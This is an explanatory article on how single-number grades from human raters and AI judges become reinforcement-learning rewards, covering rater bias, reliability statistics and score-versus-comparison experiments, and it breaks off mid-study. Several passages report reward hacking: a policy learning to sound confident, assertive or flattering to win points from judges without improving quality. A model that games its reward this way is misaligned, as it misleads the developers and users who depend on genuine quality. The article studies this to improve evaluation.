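# How reliable single-number grades are as training feedback for AI systems

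## How a grade becomes a training signal, and how grades go wrong

Developers train and test AI systems partly with grades. An evaluator reads an output, such as a model's answer to a request for advice, and gives it one number, say 7 out of 10. The evaluator may be a person (a rater) or another language model (an AI judge). The number is called a scalar score, and it comes with no explanation. In testing, the score is recorded in a table of results. In training, it also determines which way the model changes, so a grading mistake can become a habit of the model.

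Grades matter most where no program can check the answer. A person or a model has to judge a poem, for example, because there is no correct result to compare it with, as there is for a mathematics problem. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) identifies this lack of objective criteria as a key obstacle to using the training methods of mathematics on open-ended writing.

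### From a number to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, usually called the policy, produces outputs and receives a number for each, called the reward. Training then changes the policy so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely.

Suppose a user asks how to get wine out of a carpet, the policy writes an answer, and the evaluator gives it a 7. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the update that follows to one line:

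$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy answers prompt $s$ with answer $a$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. $\Psi$ is a single number that comes from the reward, and the evaluator's judgment of the answer reaches the policy only through it. If $\Psi$ is positive, the parameters move in the gradient's direction. If it is negative, they move the opposite way and the answer becomes less likely.

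A raw score is a poor choice for $\Psi$ because even a low score, such as 3, is positive. The policy would become more likely to repeat a response whether it scored 3 or 7, though the effect would be stronger for the 7. These effects balance out over very many samples, but individual updates vary widely, so trainers subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce this variation.

In group-relative training, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group's average score is the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its score minus that average. The best-known version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced. If four answers about the carpet score 7, 5, 5 and 3, the average is 5. The first answer has an advantage of +2 and becomes more likely, the last has −2 and becomes less likely, and the two answers that scored 5 have no effect.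 Standard GRPO also divides the advantage by the spread of the group's scores. Every word of the first answer has the same advantage, including the words in its weak sentences.

Many training methods add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The reward is only a proxy for what people want, as Lambert stresses, and a model trained to maximize it without constraint ends up earning high reward for behavior people don't want.

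### Two routes from the evaluator to the reward

The most direct method uses the score itself as the reward. *MatrixReward* (2026) includes GRPO runs for comparison in which an AI judge gives each answer one overall score, which replaces the right-or-wrong check used in mathematical settings. The judge's instructions can be simple. One prompt in *RLAR* (2026) contains the request, the candidate answer and a high-quality reference answer, with an instruction to score the candidate from 0 to 10.

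Other designs break the judgement up first. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes methods in which the judge works through a rubric, a written list of criteria, and returns true or false for each. A formula then turns the verdicts into a reward:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $z_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer that meets the first and third of three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2 earns 7/10, or 0.7. The formula also has room for negative weights, which suit faults: a fault lowers the top of the fraction and leaves the bottom alone. However elaborate the rubric, the policy still receives one number. *RankBuffer* (2026) makes the same observation about recent rubric methods as a group: they score each answer independently and map it to a scalar.

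The indirect method puts a reward model between the evaluator and the policy. Evaluators judge a set of answers, developers train the reward model on those judgements, and the reward model then scores the policy's answers. This suits human raters, who couldn't read every new answer in a training run that can go through thousands or even millions of batches. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* uses this method with PrefBERT, a small language model that was trained on human ratings of long answers and then supplied the reward in GRPO.

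More commonly the reward model learns from pairs. Developers take the ratings of two answers to one prompt, keep only the order, and label the answers "chosen" and "rejected". The reward model assigns them values $r_c$ and $r_r$, and training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores the chosen answer one unit above the other, the rater's choice gets a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one unit below, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss, so it raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

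Only the difference between the values enters the formula, so a rater who takes two points off everything does no harm here if the same rater scored both answers. The labels also discard the size of the gap, so 5 against 2 and 5 against 4 both become "chosen, rejected". Meta's Llama 2 team tried to keep this information by subtracting a margin inside $\sigma$ (5 − 2 = 3 in the first case), which forces the reward model to separate clearly unequal answers by more. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing its benefit shrink with scale.

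### What a score contains

On either route the policy learns from whatever went into the evaluator's number, and quality is only one ingredient. A simple measurement model separates four:

score = true quality + evaluator's severity + evaluator-by-output disagreement + noise

$$x_{ijt} = q_i + s_j + d_{ij} + n_{ijt}$$

The score $x_{ijt}$ is what evaluator $j$ gives output $i$ on occasion $t$. The term $q_i$ is the output's true quality. The term $s_j$ is the evaluator's consistent offset across outputs, negative for a severe evaluator and positive for a lenient one. The term $d_{ij}$ is the evaluator's additional offset for this particular output. The noise $n_{ijt}$ is the part of the score that would change if the same evaluator scored the same output again.

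Suppose an answer's true quality is 6. The judge takes a point off every answer, takes off another because of a dislike of bullet points, and happens to be a point generous this time, so the grade is 6 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 5. Nobody can recover these parts from the 5 alone. Several evaluators have to score the same outputs to show how severe each one is, and the same evaluator has to score an output more than once to separate noise from disagreement. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) describes the ideal as a complete grid, in which every rater judges every person on every quality. It warns about the common case where many raters judge one person. A high average could then mean lenient raters or an exceptional person, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

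Nobody observes true quality, for which Saal and his co-authors borrow the phrase "eye-of-God-reality". In practice, a reference standard, such as the average of a trained panel, has to stand in for it, so "severe" means severe relative to that standard.

These ideas come from research on how people rate other people. Edward Thorndike described halo in 1920. Two years later Kingsbury listed halo alongside "high-low raters" and a fear of making distinctions, and by 1931 Kneeland and Ford had introduced the terms "lenient" and "severe". Saal and colleagues recount this history and sort the errors by their effects on the average, the spread, and the relations between qualities. Linacre's many-facet Rasch measurement (1989) is related to the model above but more formal. It treats the rater as one facet of the score and estimates rater severity separately from candidate ability and task difficulty.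 *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applies it to AI judges of school essays.

### The errors one by one

Suppose three answers have true qualities of 3, 6 and 9.

Noise is the part of a score that would change if the judge scored the same answer again. For example, a noisy judge might score the middle answer three times and give it 5, 7 and 6. Leniency and severity are steady tendencies to score above or below the reference. A lenient judge gives the three answers 4, 7 and 10, while a severe judge gives them 1, 4 and 7.

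Compression, which psychologists call range restriction, is the use of a narrower range of scores than the real differences warrant. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 keep the three answers in order but reduce the gap between best and worst from six points to two. In the measurement model, this judge has an average offset of +2, and the compression appears in the disagreement term, which is +2 for the worst answer, 0 for the middle one and −2 for the best. Central tendency is the special case where the scores cluster around the midpoint of the scale, as in 5, 5 and 6. Saal and colleagues insist on distinguishing the two terms because textbooks had blurred them. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 show range restriction but not central tendency, since they are not clustered around the midpoint.

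The halo effect can occur only when there is more than one quality to judge. Suppose an answer deserves 4 for accuracy and 9 for clarity, but the judge forms a good general impression of it and gives it 8 for accuracy. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, found this pattern in a 1915 study of employees at two large industrial corporations. Ratings of the same man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability correlated very highly and very evenly. The evenness is suspicious because separate traits have no obvious reason to correlate to the same degree. Thorndike concluded that the raters thought of a man as generally rather good or rather inferior and let that feeling "color the judgments of the qualities".

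In a milder reading that Saal and his co-authors take from Nisbett and Wilson, the general impression may only fill in where the evidence on a quality is ambiguous. An experiment is needed to show that it overrides clear evidence. Uniform scores on a single output don't prove either effect, because some outputs are good in every respect.

Drift is a change in the evaluator over time. For example, a judge might give an answer 6 in March and the identical answer 5 in June, perhaps because its provider has replaced the underlying model. Inflation is a rise in scores without a matching rise in quality. For example, the average score might go from 6 to 8 over a training run while a trusted reference score stays at 6. Drift toward leniency would cause inflation, but inflation can also occur when the evaluator never changes. Training raises the total score, which it can do by raising the disagreement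 term as well as quality. If the judge adds a point for a confident tone, a policy can gain that point by sounding confident.

These errors are harder to diagnose from scores alone than to define. The studies that Saal and colleagues reviewed most often tested for leniency by checking whether the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. But accurate ratings of weight lifters' strength should also average above the midpoint, and one would hope the same is true for a policy late in training. The average can also hide lenient raters. If half the raters average 8 and the other half average 3, the overall mean is 5.5, the midpoint of a 1 to 10 scale. In another study, the same three researchers had police sergeants rate their subordinates on two kinds of form. One form looked less lenient when judged by its average ratings, and the other looked less lenient when judged by the skewness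 of its ratings. A report that a judge is lenient therefore has to state which measure it used.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between outputs. If true quality varies across a batch with a variance of 4 and noise adds a variance of 1, reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Averaging four scorings of each output cuts the noise variance to 0.25 and raises reliability to 0.94. But repeated scoring doesn't correct for the evaluator's severity or tastes. Sunkavalli found that repeated calls to AI judges made their scores stable, but on most of the tests the scores were still less accurate than a second trained human's. Averaging over several evaluators removes more of the error, as long as their tastes differ.

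Validity is whether the scores measure the quality they are meant to measure. A judge that scored answers by word count alone would be highly reliable, because it would give the same answer the same score every time and its scores would reflect real differences in length. But it would be useless as a measure of helpfulness. This example exaggerates a known weakness, since *RankBuffer* notes that AI judges remain sensitive to verbosity.

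Agreement between evaluators doesn't show that their grades are valid either, because the evaluators may share a bias. Saal and colleagues cite data from Borman (1975) suggesting that raters who learned to avoid halo agreed with one another less but described performance more accurately. Presumably some of their earlier agreement came from shared halo.

Correlation with a trusted standard looks like a stronger check, but it ignores any constant offset:

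| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Evaluator A | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Evaluator B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Both evaluators correlate perfectly with the standard, yet they differ from each other by three points on every answer. Correlation also doesn't detect uniform compression of the sort described above, since 7, 8 and 9 correlate perfectly with 3, 6 and 9. With a pass mark of 6, the standard passes two of the four answers, evaluator A passes all four, and evaluator B passes one. Sunkavalli's audit, a single-author preprint, found that twelve real AI judges had similar correlations with human marks but differed greatly in severity.

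How much harm the offset does depends on how training uses the scores. Group-relative training subtracts the group's average score, which removes the offset, so the four answers get the same advantages, from −1.5 to +1.5, whether evaluator A or evaluator B scores them all. But if evaluator A scores the first answer and evaluator B scores the last, both get a 6, and the worst answer in the group ties with the best.

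## Choosing between a score, a comparison and a checklist

One way to avoid such accidental ties between evaluators is to have them pick the better of two answers or work through a checklist of yes/no questions instead of giving an overall score.

### What each format keeps and loses

An evaluator's severity should have little effect on a comparison, because it shifts their judgment of both outputs by the same amount. A harsh evaluator and a lenient one with the same tastes should therefore usually pick the same winner. An evaluator's tastes still affect the choice, and when two outputs are equally good, the choice depends only on taste and noise.

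A comparison discards how good the answers are, as well as the size of the difference between them. Suppose the answers in one pair deserve scores of 2 and 3, and those in another deserve 8 and 9. Both pairs produce the same judgement, "the second is better", even though neither answer in the first pair is good enough to show a user.

An overall score records how good an output is and how much better it is than another, but it also depends on how severe the evaluator is and what the evaluator takes a 7 to mean. Scoring takes fewer judgements when there are many outputs. Scoring sixteen answers to one prompt takes 16 judgements, while comparing each with every other takes 120. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had GPT-3.5-Turbo score five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions and also compare them in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The scores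 cost $150 and the comparisons cost $600.

Like a score, a checklist judges one output at a time, so it shows how good an answer is in absolute terms. An answer that meets 2 of 10 criteria is poor regardless of how good the other answers are. The evaluator's strictness affects the result less because the questions are narrower, though a strict evaluator will still answer "no" more often than a lenient one. A checklist doesn't record how well an answer meets each criterion, so an answer that barely explains a step and one that explains it superbly both get a "yes". It also doesn't measure any quality that isn't on the list.

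### Turning comparisons back into numbers

Developers who collect comparisons have to convert them into a reward for each output. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a strength $r$ and sets the probability that output 1 beats output 2 at

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The pairwise loss for reward models in the last section is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose two answers have strengths of 2 and 0.5. Then $e^{2}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{0.5}$ about 1.65, so the first answer wins with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 1.65), or 82%. Strengths of 12 and 10.5 also give 82%, so the probability doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

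Fitting the model means estimating each answer's strength from how often it wins. If the first answer wins 82 of 100 comparisons, its estimated strength is about 1.5 higher than the other's. Many comparisons therefore recover some information about the gap between two answers, but this gap measures how consistently evaluators prefer one answer, not how much better it is. If every evaluator notices the same trivial spelling mistake, the answer without it wins every time and the fitted gap grows without limit.

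The model also assumes that an output is equally strong whatever it is compared with, and real judgements don't always fit that. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) looked for cycles in the choices of two Llama 3 judges. The larger judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 7.6% of cases, and the smaller one did so in 10.8%. When the judges ranked three answers at once, replacing one answer with a new one reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. Noise may account for some of these reversals.

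### Scores against comparisons in experiments

People tend to find comparing easier than scoring, which might make comparisons more reliable. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on machine translations of TED talks from German into English. They chose 400 pairs of translations, similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen students scored the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and fourteen compared the pairs. Both groups judged a quarter of the material twice. The students found comparing only slightly easier, rating it 5.7 against 4.8 for scoring on a ten-point scale.

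The researchers measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance:

| | Five-point scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All raters, raw judgements | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All raters, each rater's scores standardized | 0.28 | not possible |
| Only the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

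Scores and comparisons were equally reliable when all raters were included. Individual raters repeated their own judgements more consistently when comparing (0.51) than when scoring (0.40), but with so few raters the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later cited the experiment as evidence that scores are more reliable than comparisons (0.51 against 0.39), but those figures cover only the eight scorers and five comparers who remained after the researchers dropped the less self-consistent raters. Dropping disputed items instead of raters makes comparisons slightly more reliable than scores.

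Scores were better training material than comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on the scores and one on the comparisons, and used each to train a translation system. The system's BLEU score, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with scores and to 27.8 with comparisons. Simulated judgements without human noise gave almost the same results (28.2 and 27.8), so unreliable raters can't explain the difference. Scores may have done better because 800 scored translations give a reward model more to learn from than 400 choices. The researchers suspected that the reward models had overfitted to such a small dataset.

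Bansal's team ranked answers by their scores from 1 to 7 and checked the rankings against direct comparisons of the same answers, allowing ties in both. The results conflicted in 58% of 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo and in 59% of 500 comparisons by people.

In most of the conflicts, one format gave a tie and the other named a winner. The two formats named opposite winners in only 9% of all GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons and 14% of the human ones. But among the pairs where both formats named a winner, they named opposite ones 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% for people.

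Much of this could be ordinary disagreement between annotators. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's comparisons matched the majority view of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Under the same rule, the human scores and human comparisons in their data match about 63% of the time. By this rough estimate, changing the format reduced agreement no more than changing the annotator did.

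The format had a clearer effect when the same researchers tested trained models. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, then had each pick the best of 64 answers from the same language model. Human annotators compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. Compared with a random pick, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained model raised it by 5.3. When annotators scored the answers rather than comparing them, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained model.

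The two teams disagree about which format works better for training. Kreutzer's team got better results with scores, as measured by overlap with a reference translation. Bansal's team found a large advantage for comparisons, but only when the final test also used comparisons. A developer who trains and tests in the same format should repeat the test in another format before trusting the size of a gain.

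### Comparisons are easier to distract

Neither experiment tested outputs deliberately styled to please the evaluator, which a policy can learn to produce. Tripathi's team did, using four open-weight judges from the Llama and Qwen families. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and had another model rewrite the answer the judge ranked lower. That model was told to make the answer sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing the facts. In direct comparisons, the judge switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time. When the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preference flipped only about 9% of the time.

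The measurement model suggests a partial explanation. A judge's slight preference for confident prose can decide a comparison between two similar answers but may be too weak to change a score by a whole point. The researchers also had judges assess pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

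A judge that gave everything a 5 would also rarely change its verdict, so low flip rates alone don't prove that scoring is better. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a test in which one response broke formatting instructions, so a program could verify which response was correct. After they made the faulty response more assertive, judges comparing the two directly picked the correct one much less often, particularly when the fault was mild. Judges scoring each response separately stayed about as accurate.

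This is good evidence for scoring answers separately, but it has limits. MT-Bench has no objective standard of quality, and some of the rewritten answers may really have been better to read. The judges were models from 2024, and the researchers left out GPT models, partly because they were so sensitive to the order of the answers.

The findings also seem to conflict with Bansal's, where winning answers were no longer than losing ones, but the two studies compared different kinds of answers. Bansal's all came from one model with no incentive to pad them, whereas Tripathi's team deliberately added the distracting style. Training is closer to Tripathi's setup, because it reinforces whatever style the judge rewards. The tie rates differ too, and the way a study handles answer order can matter as much as its choice of judge. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, 47% of Bansal's comparisons were ties.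 Bansal's team recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed the winner, while Tripathi's combined the judge's probabilities from both orders.

Newer judges can often find the better answer without seeing the two side by side. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight judges on 620 answer pairs from JudgeBench, where exactly one answer in each pair is verifiably correct. The judges scored the answers separately, and their scores identified the correct one in 82% to 88% of pairs. The experiment didn't include direct comparisons, so it can't show which format is more accurate.

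Separate scores look like the safer default for training against an AI judge, as long as the same judge scores every output in the group. Comparisons are more attractive when the raters are people who differ in how harshly they grade and who each see only a few outputs.

### How to write the scale

A developer who chooses scores still has to decide how long the scale should be. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six AI judges score the same 150 items on three scales. They compared the average human score with the average AI score using an intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one side consistently scores higher.

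| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Open-ended questions (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but it beat 0–100 by only 0.013, and each benchmark contributed just 25 items. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, which is probably the closest of these benchmarks to the open-ended answers that developers grade in training. The raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment compared ranges of numbers and did not test whether a scale of five or six whole numbers is too coarse.

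There is firmer evidence that developers can't convert scores from one scale to another and expect the same judgements. Li and colleagues rescaled each judge's three sets of scores to a common range and measured how well they matched. Agreement averaged 0.95 on judgements of toxic text but 0.74 on MT-Bench, where it was lowest for a small Mistral model, at 0.48. The judges ran at a setting that makes their output partly random, so some of this mismatch would have occurred without a change of scale.

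The order and labels of the scale also affect individual scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) varied both for five AI judges in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. On BiGGen Bench, a collection of answers with a separate rubric for each task, listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Replacing the numerals with letter grades changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores and 31% of Qwen3-8B's.

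But these changes hardly affected accuracy. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.57 with the standard prompt, 0.58 with descending order and 0.56 with letter grades. The researchers recommend unconventional formats, such as descending order or letter grades, but which one helped varied by judge. A developer would do better to choose one format, test it on the judge being used, and keep it.

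Adding a reference answer to the prompt had a larger effect. One worth 5 changed between 35% and 49% of scores, and generally brought GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the Mistral judge closer to human scores. Reference answers worth 1 to 4 pulled several judges' scores towards that of the reference answer. If a prompt contains only one reference answer, it should be one that deserves full marks.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many scores change when the prompt stays the same. When Kim's team ran identical prompts twice with the randomness setting at zero, Qwen3.5-27B still changed 19% of its scores for summaries.

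They used this repeat run as the baseline for a test of the scale's direction. On a five-point scale, they reversed the numbers so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant the lowest quality, and kept the criteria the same. They then converted each reversed score $s$ back with $6 - s$ and calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

where $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the share of scores that stayed the same in the repeat run and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the share that stayed the same after the reversal. On the summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated 97.7% of its scores but matched only 80.8% under the reversed scale, a loss of 16.9 points. GPT-5.4 matched a similar 81.9% under the reversed scale, but it repeated only 86.2% to begin with, so the reversal itself cost it about 4 points. Without the baseline, the two judges would have looked equally sensitive to direction.

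Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks, and the loss exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations. They propose scoring every output with the scale in both directions, converting the scores to the same direction, and averaging them. This improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases and accuracy on answer pairs in 17 of 21, but many of the gains were small and the method doubles the cost. Some of the improvement on pairs may also come from averaging two scores, which produces fewer ties whatever the direction of the scale.

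### When a checklist helps

In the reversal test, six of the seven judges were steadiest when judging consistency, which is whether a summary's claims follow from the source text. They were least steady on coherence or relevance, which call for an overall impression. Kim's team offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, but it suggests that checklists should work best for qualities that an evaluator can check against something definite.

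The difficulty with checklists is writing good ones. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), Fu, Yang and colleagues count Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) among the methods in which a model drafts the criteria in one or a few calls. They found that checklists written from a single point of view worked well for grading in technically structured subjects, but less well where they left out important criteria.

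One example is a request to analyse the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A checklist written from a single point of view gave the highest weight to covering all the companies and describing each one's strategy and history. An answer that went through companies one by one, starting with Apple and Amazon, passed. But no single response can do what the user asked, and the checklist had no criterion requiring the response to admit this.

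Fu's team instead had a model write criteria in five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. The combined list rewarded calling the task impractical and proposing a narrower one. When GPT-OSS-120B both wrote such lists and judged with them, it identified the better answer in 74.5% of cases on RewardBench-2, against 64.4% for the best competing method. Training with such lists also produced better policies, by 1.7 points on BiGGen Bench and 3.4 points on a set of difficult health questions.

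The competing methods in these tests also used checklists, so the results don't show that a checklist beats a single overall score. A rough comparison across studies suggests that plain scores may work better for questions with one correct answer. On JudgeBench, GPT-OSS-120B reached 74.8% with the five-role checklists and 81.8% with plain scores in Kim's experiment. This is weak evidence, because the prompts differed and the selection of pairs may have too. But a checklist is plausibly of limited use when its author doesn't know the correct answer and so can't make it a criterion.

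Even a good checklist still requires overall judgement, because someone has to decide how much each item counts. Suppose a checklist for the carpet question has four items: blot the stain without rubbing, test the cleaner on a hidden patch, list the materials, and write clearly. One answer meets only the first item, and another meets only the last two. With equal weights, the second answer wins by 0.5 to 0.25. If blotting has a weight of 3 and the other items 1 each, the evaluator's yes/no marks stay the same, but the first answer wins by 0.5 to 0.33.

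In the method of Fu and colleagues, the model that writes a criterion also sets its weight, using 3 for a core need, 2 for a significant issue and 1 for polish. This is a three-point rating scale, so it is open to the same problems as other rating scales. Similar criteria can also add weight to the same point unnoticed, because the method deletes only criteria with identical wording. The combined NASDAQ list has one item for acknowledging that covering every company is impractical and another for acknowledging that the request is too broad. These items make nearly the same point, but each has a weight of 3, so together they account for 6 of the list's 25 units of weight.

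## Checking human raters

A checklist with well-chosen weights still fails if raters apply it differently from one another or from one day to the next. A developer can check for this by arranging some of the scoring to test the raters' consistency.

### A grid with hidden repeats

The developer picks outputs that range from poor to excellent and has several raters score all of them without conferring, which is a small version of the complete grid that Saal and his colleagues described. The developer later puts some of the outputs back in each rater's queue unannounced, after enough time that the rater is unlikely to remember the first score. Raters who recognise a repeat may try to match their earlier score, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

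Suppose three raters score four outputs from 1 to 10:

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Output 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Output 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Output 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The bottom row shows how severe each rater is. Rater A averages a point above the panel and rater C a point below. The difference can't come from the outputs, because all the raters scored the same four. The grid can't show whether the panel as a whole is lenient, since that requires a trusted outside standard.

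Output 1 averages 7 and rater A scores one point above average, so A's expected score for it is 8. A gave it 9, which leaves +1 unexplained. This remainder combines A's particular liking for output 1 with noise, and having the raters score everything again separates the two. Suppose six of the twelve scores stay the same and six change by one point. The average squared change is then 0.5. Both the old and new scores contain noise, so the noise variance of a single score is half of that, 0.25.

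### Two agreement statistics

The intraclass correlation turns such a grid into an estimate of reliability. It needs three variances, which come from the table as follows.

- **Remainders.** Their squares add up to 6. Dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives a variance of 1.
- **Outputs.** The output averages (7, 6, 4 and 3) have a variance of 3.33. Each is an average of three scores and so contains a third of the remainder variance. Subtracting 0.33 leaves 3.
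- **Raters.** The rater averages (6, 5 and 4) have a variance of 1. Each is an average of four scores, so subtracting a quarter of the remainder variance leaves 0.75.

There are two common versions of the statistic:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{3}{3 + 0.75 + 1} = 0.63 \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{3}{3 + 1} = 0.75$$

The agreement version counts differences in rater severity as error and is the right one when different raters score different outputs and training uses the unadjusted scores. The consistency version ignores those differences, which is reasonable when one rater scores every output in a group and training subtracts the group's average.

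The same variances can be used to work out what would improve the scores. Averaging three raters' scores divides both 0.75 and 1 by three, which raises the agreement version to 0.84. Having one rater score everything many times could remove only the 0.25 of the remainder that is noise, because the other 0.75 is settled disagreement about particular outputs. Estimates from a grid this small would be very rough, so a real check needs far more outputs.

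Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two scores for the same output, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the table. Here $D_o$ is 3.5 and $D_e$ is 8, so alpha is 0.56. Consistent differences in severity between raters lower alpha. Subtracting each rater's offset raises it to 0.77, and Kreutzer's team got a similar but smaller gain by standardizing their students' translation scores. Alpha also works when some scores are missing, so it suits projects where each rater sees only part of the material. For categories such as "pass" and "fail", the squared difference is replaced by 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

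Both statistics depend on how varied the outputs are. If the table contained only outputs 1 and 2, alpha would be 0, even though no rater had changed a score. Late in training, a policy may produce answers that are all fairly good, and alpha can then fall sharply even if the raters are as careful as before. Developers should therefore also report the typical disagreement in points.

### Fifteen experts on one scale

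Expert raters with clear instructions may still use a scale in different ways. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting to judge 150 works. Separate panels of five covered flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting, with 50 works in each category. Each expert scored all 50 works in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Beforehand, the experts studied reference paintings that illustrated each level of the scale, and they could reopen these while they worked.

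Their average scores still ranged from 2.30 for the harshest expert to 3.65 for the most generous. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) varied by expert from 10% to 81%, so one expert used the scale almost as a yes/no question while another mostly gave scores from 2 to 4. The panels saw different paintings, which may explain part of the gap in averages, though the researchers had drawn each set from good, medium and poor work. All five members of a panel gave the same score only 5.7% of the time.

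The experts agreed more closely on the order of the paintings. The rankings implied by two experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.62. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking and close to 0 when their rankings are unrelated, was 0.70. It rose to 0.80 when the same experts compared paintings in pairs, but the comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, compared with 7 for the scoring.

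The ranking from one expert's scores correlated 0.79 with the full panel's, and averaging three experts' scores raised this to 0.91. Both correlations are inflated because the full panel includes the experts being compared with it. Removing one of the five experts barely changed the overall ranking (correlation 0.95) but replaced about three of the top ten paintings. The change in the top ten matters more to a developer who trains only on the best-rated outputs.

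The study also included hidden repeats of 10 paintings and 30 pairs for each expert. The experts gave the same verdict on repeated pairs between 78% and 93% of the time. The researchers flagged the experts who were furthest from the consensus and reviewed their work, but excluded nobody. That was sensible, since distance from the consensus isn't proof of carelessness.

To get a common scale, Zhao and colleagues used the comparisons for the order of the paintings and the scores for the scale. They chose as anchors the paintings whose scores the experts disagreed about least, and converted each painting's strength $q$, estimated from the comparisons, into a score:

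$$\hat{s} = 1 + 4\,\sigma(aq + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the result between 1 and 5. The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ so that the anchors landed near their average expert scores, which puts the scores on a scale that these experts share. With anchors, two ways of estimating strength gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them.

### Expectations and moving standards

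Raters who agree may still share a bias, possibly from what they have heard about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models and a web page describing it. A third of them read an accurate description, another third read about a stronger model than the one they were using, and the rest read about a weaker one. Everyone then used their model to generate an image, write a message for a job application and invent humorous acronyms.

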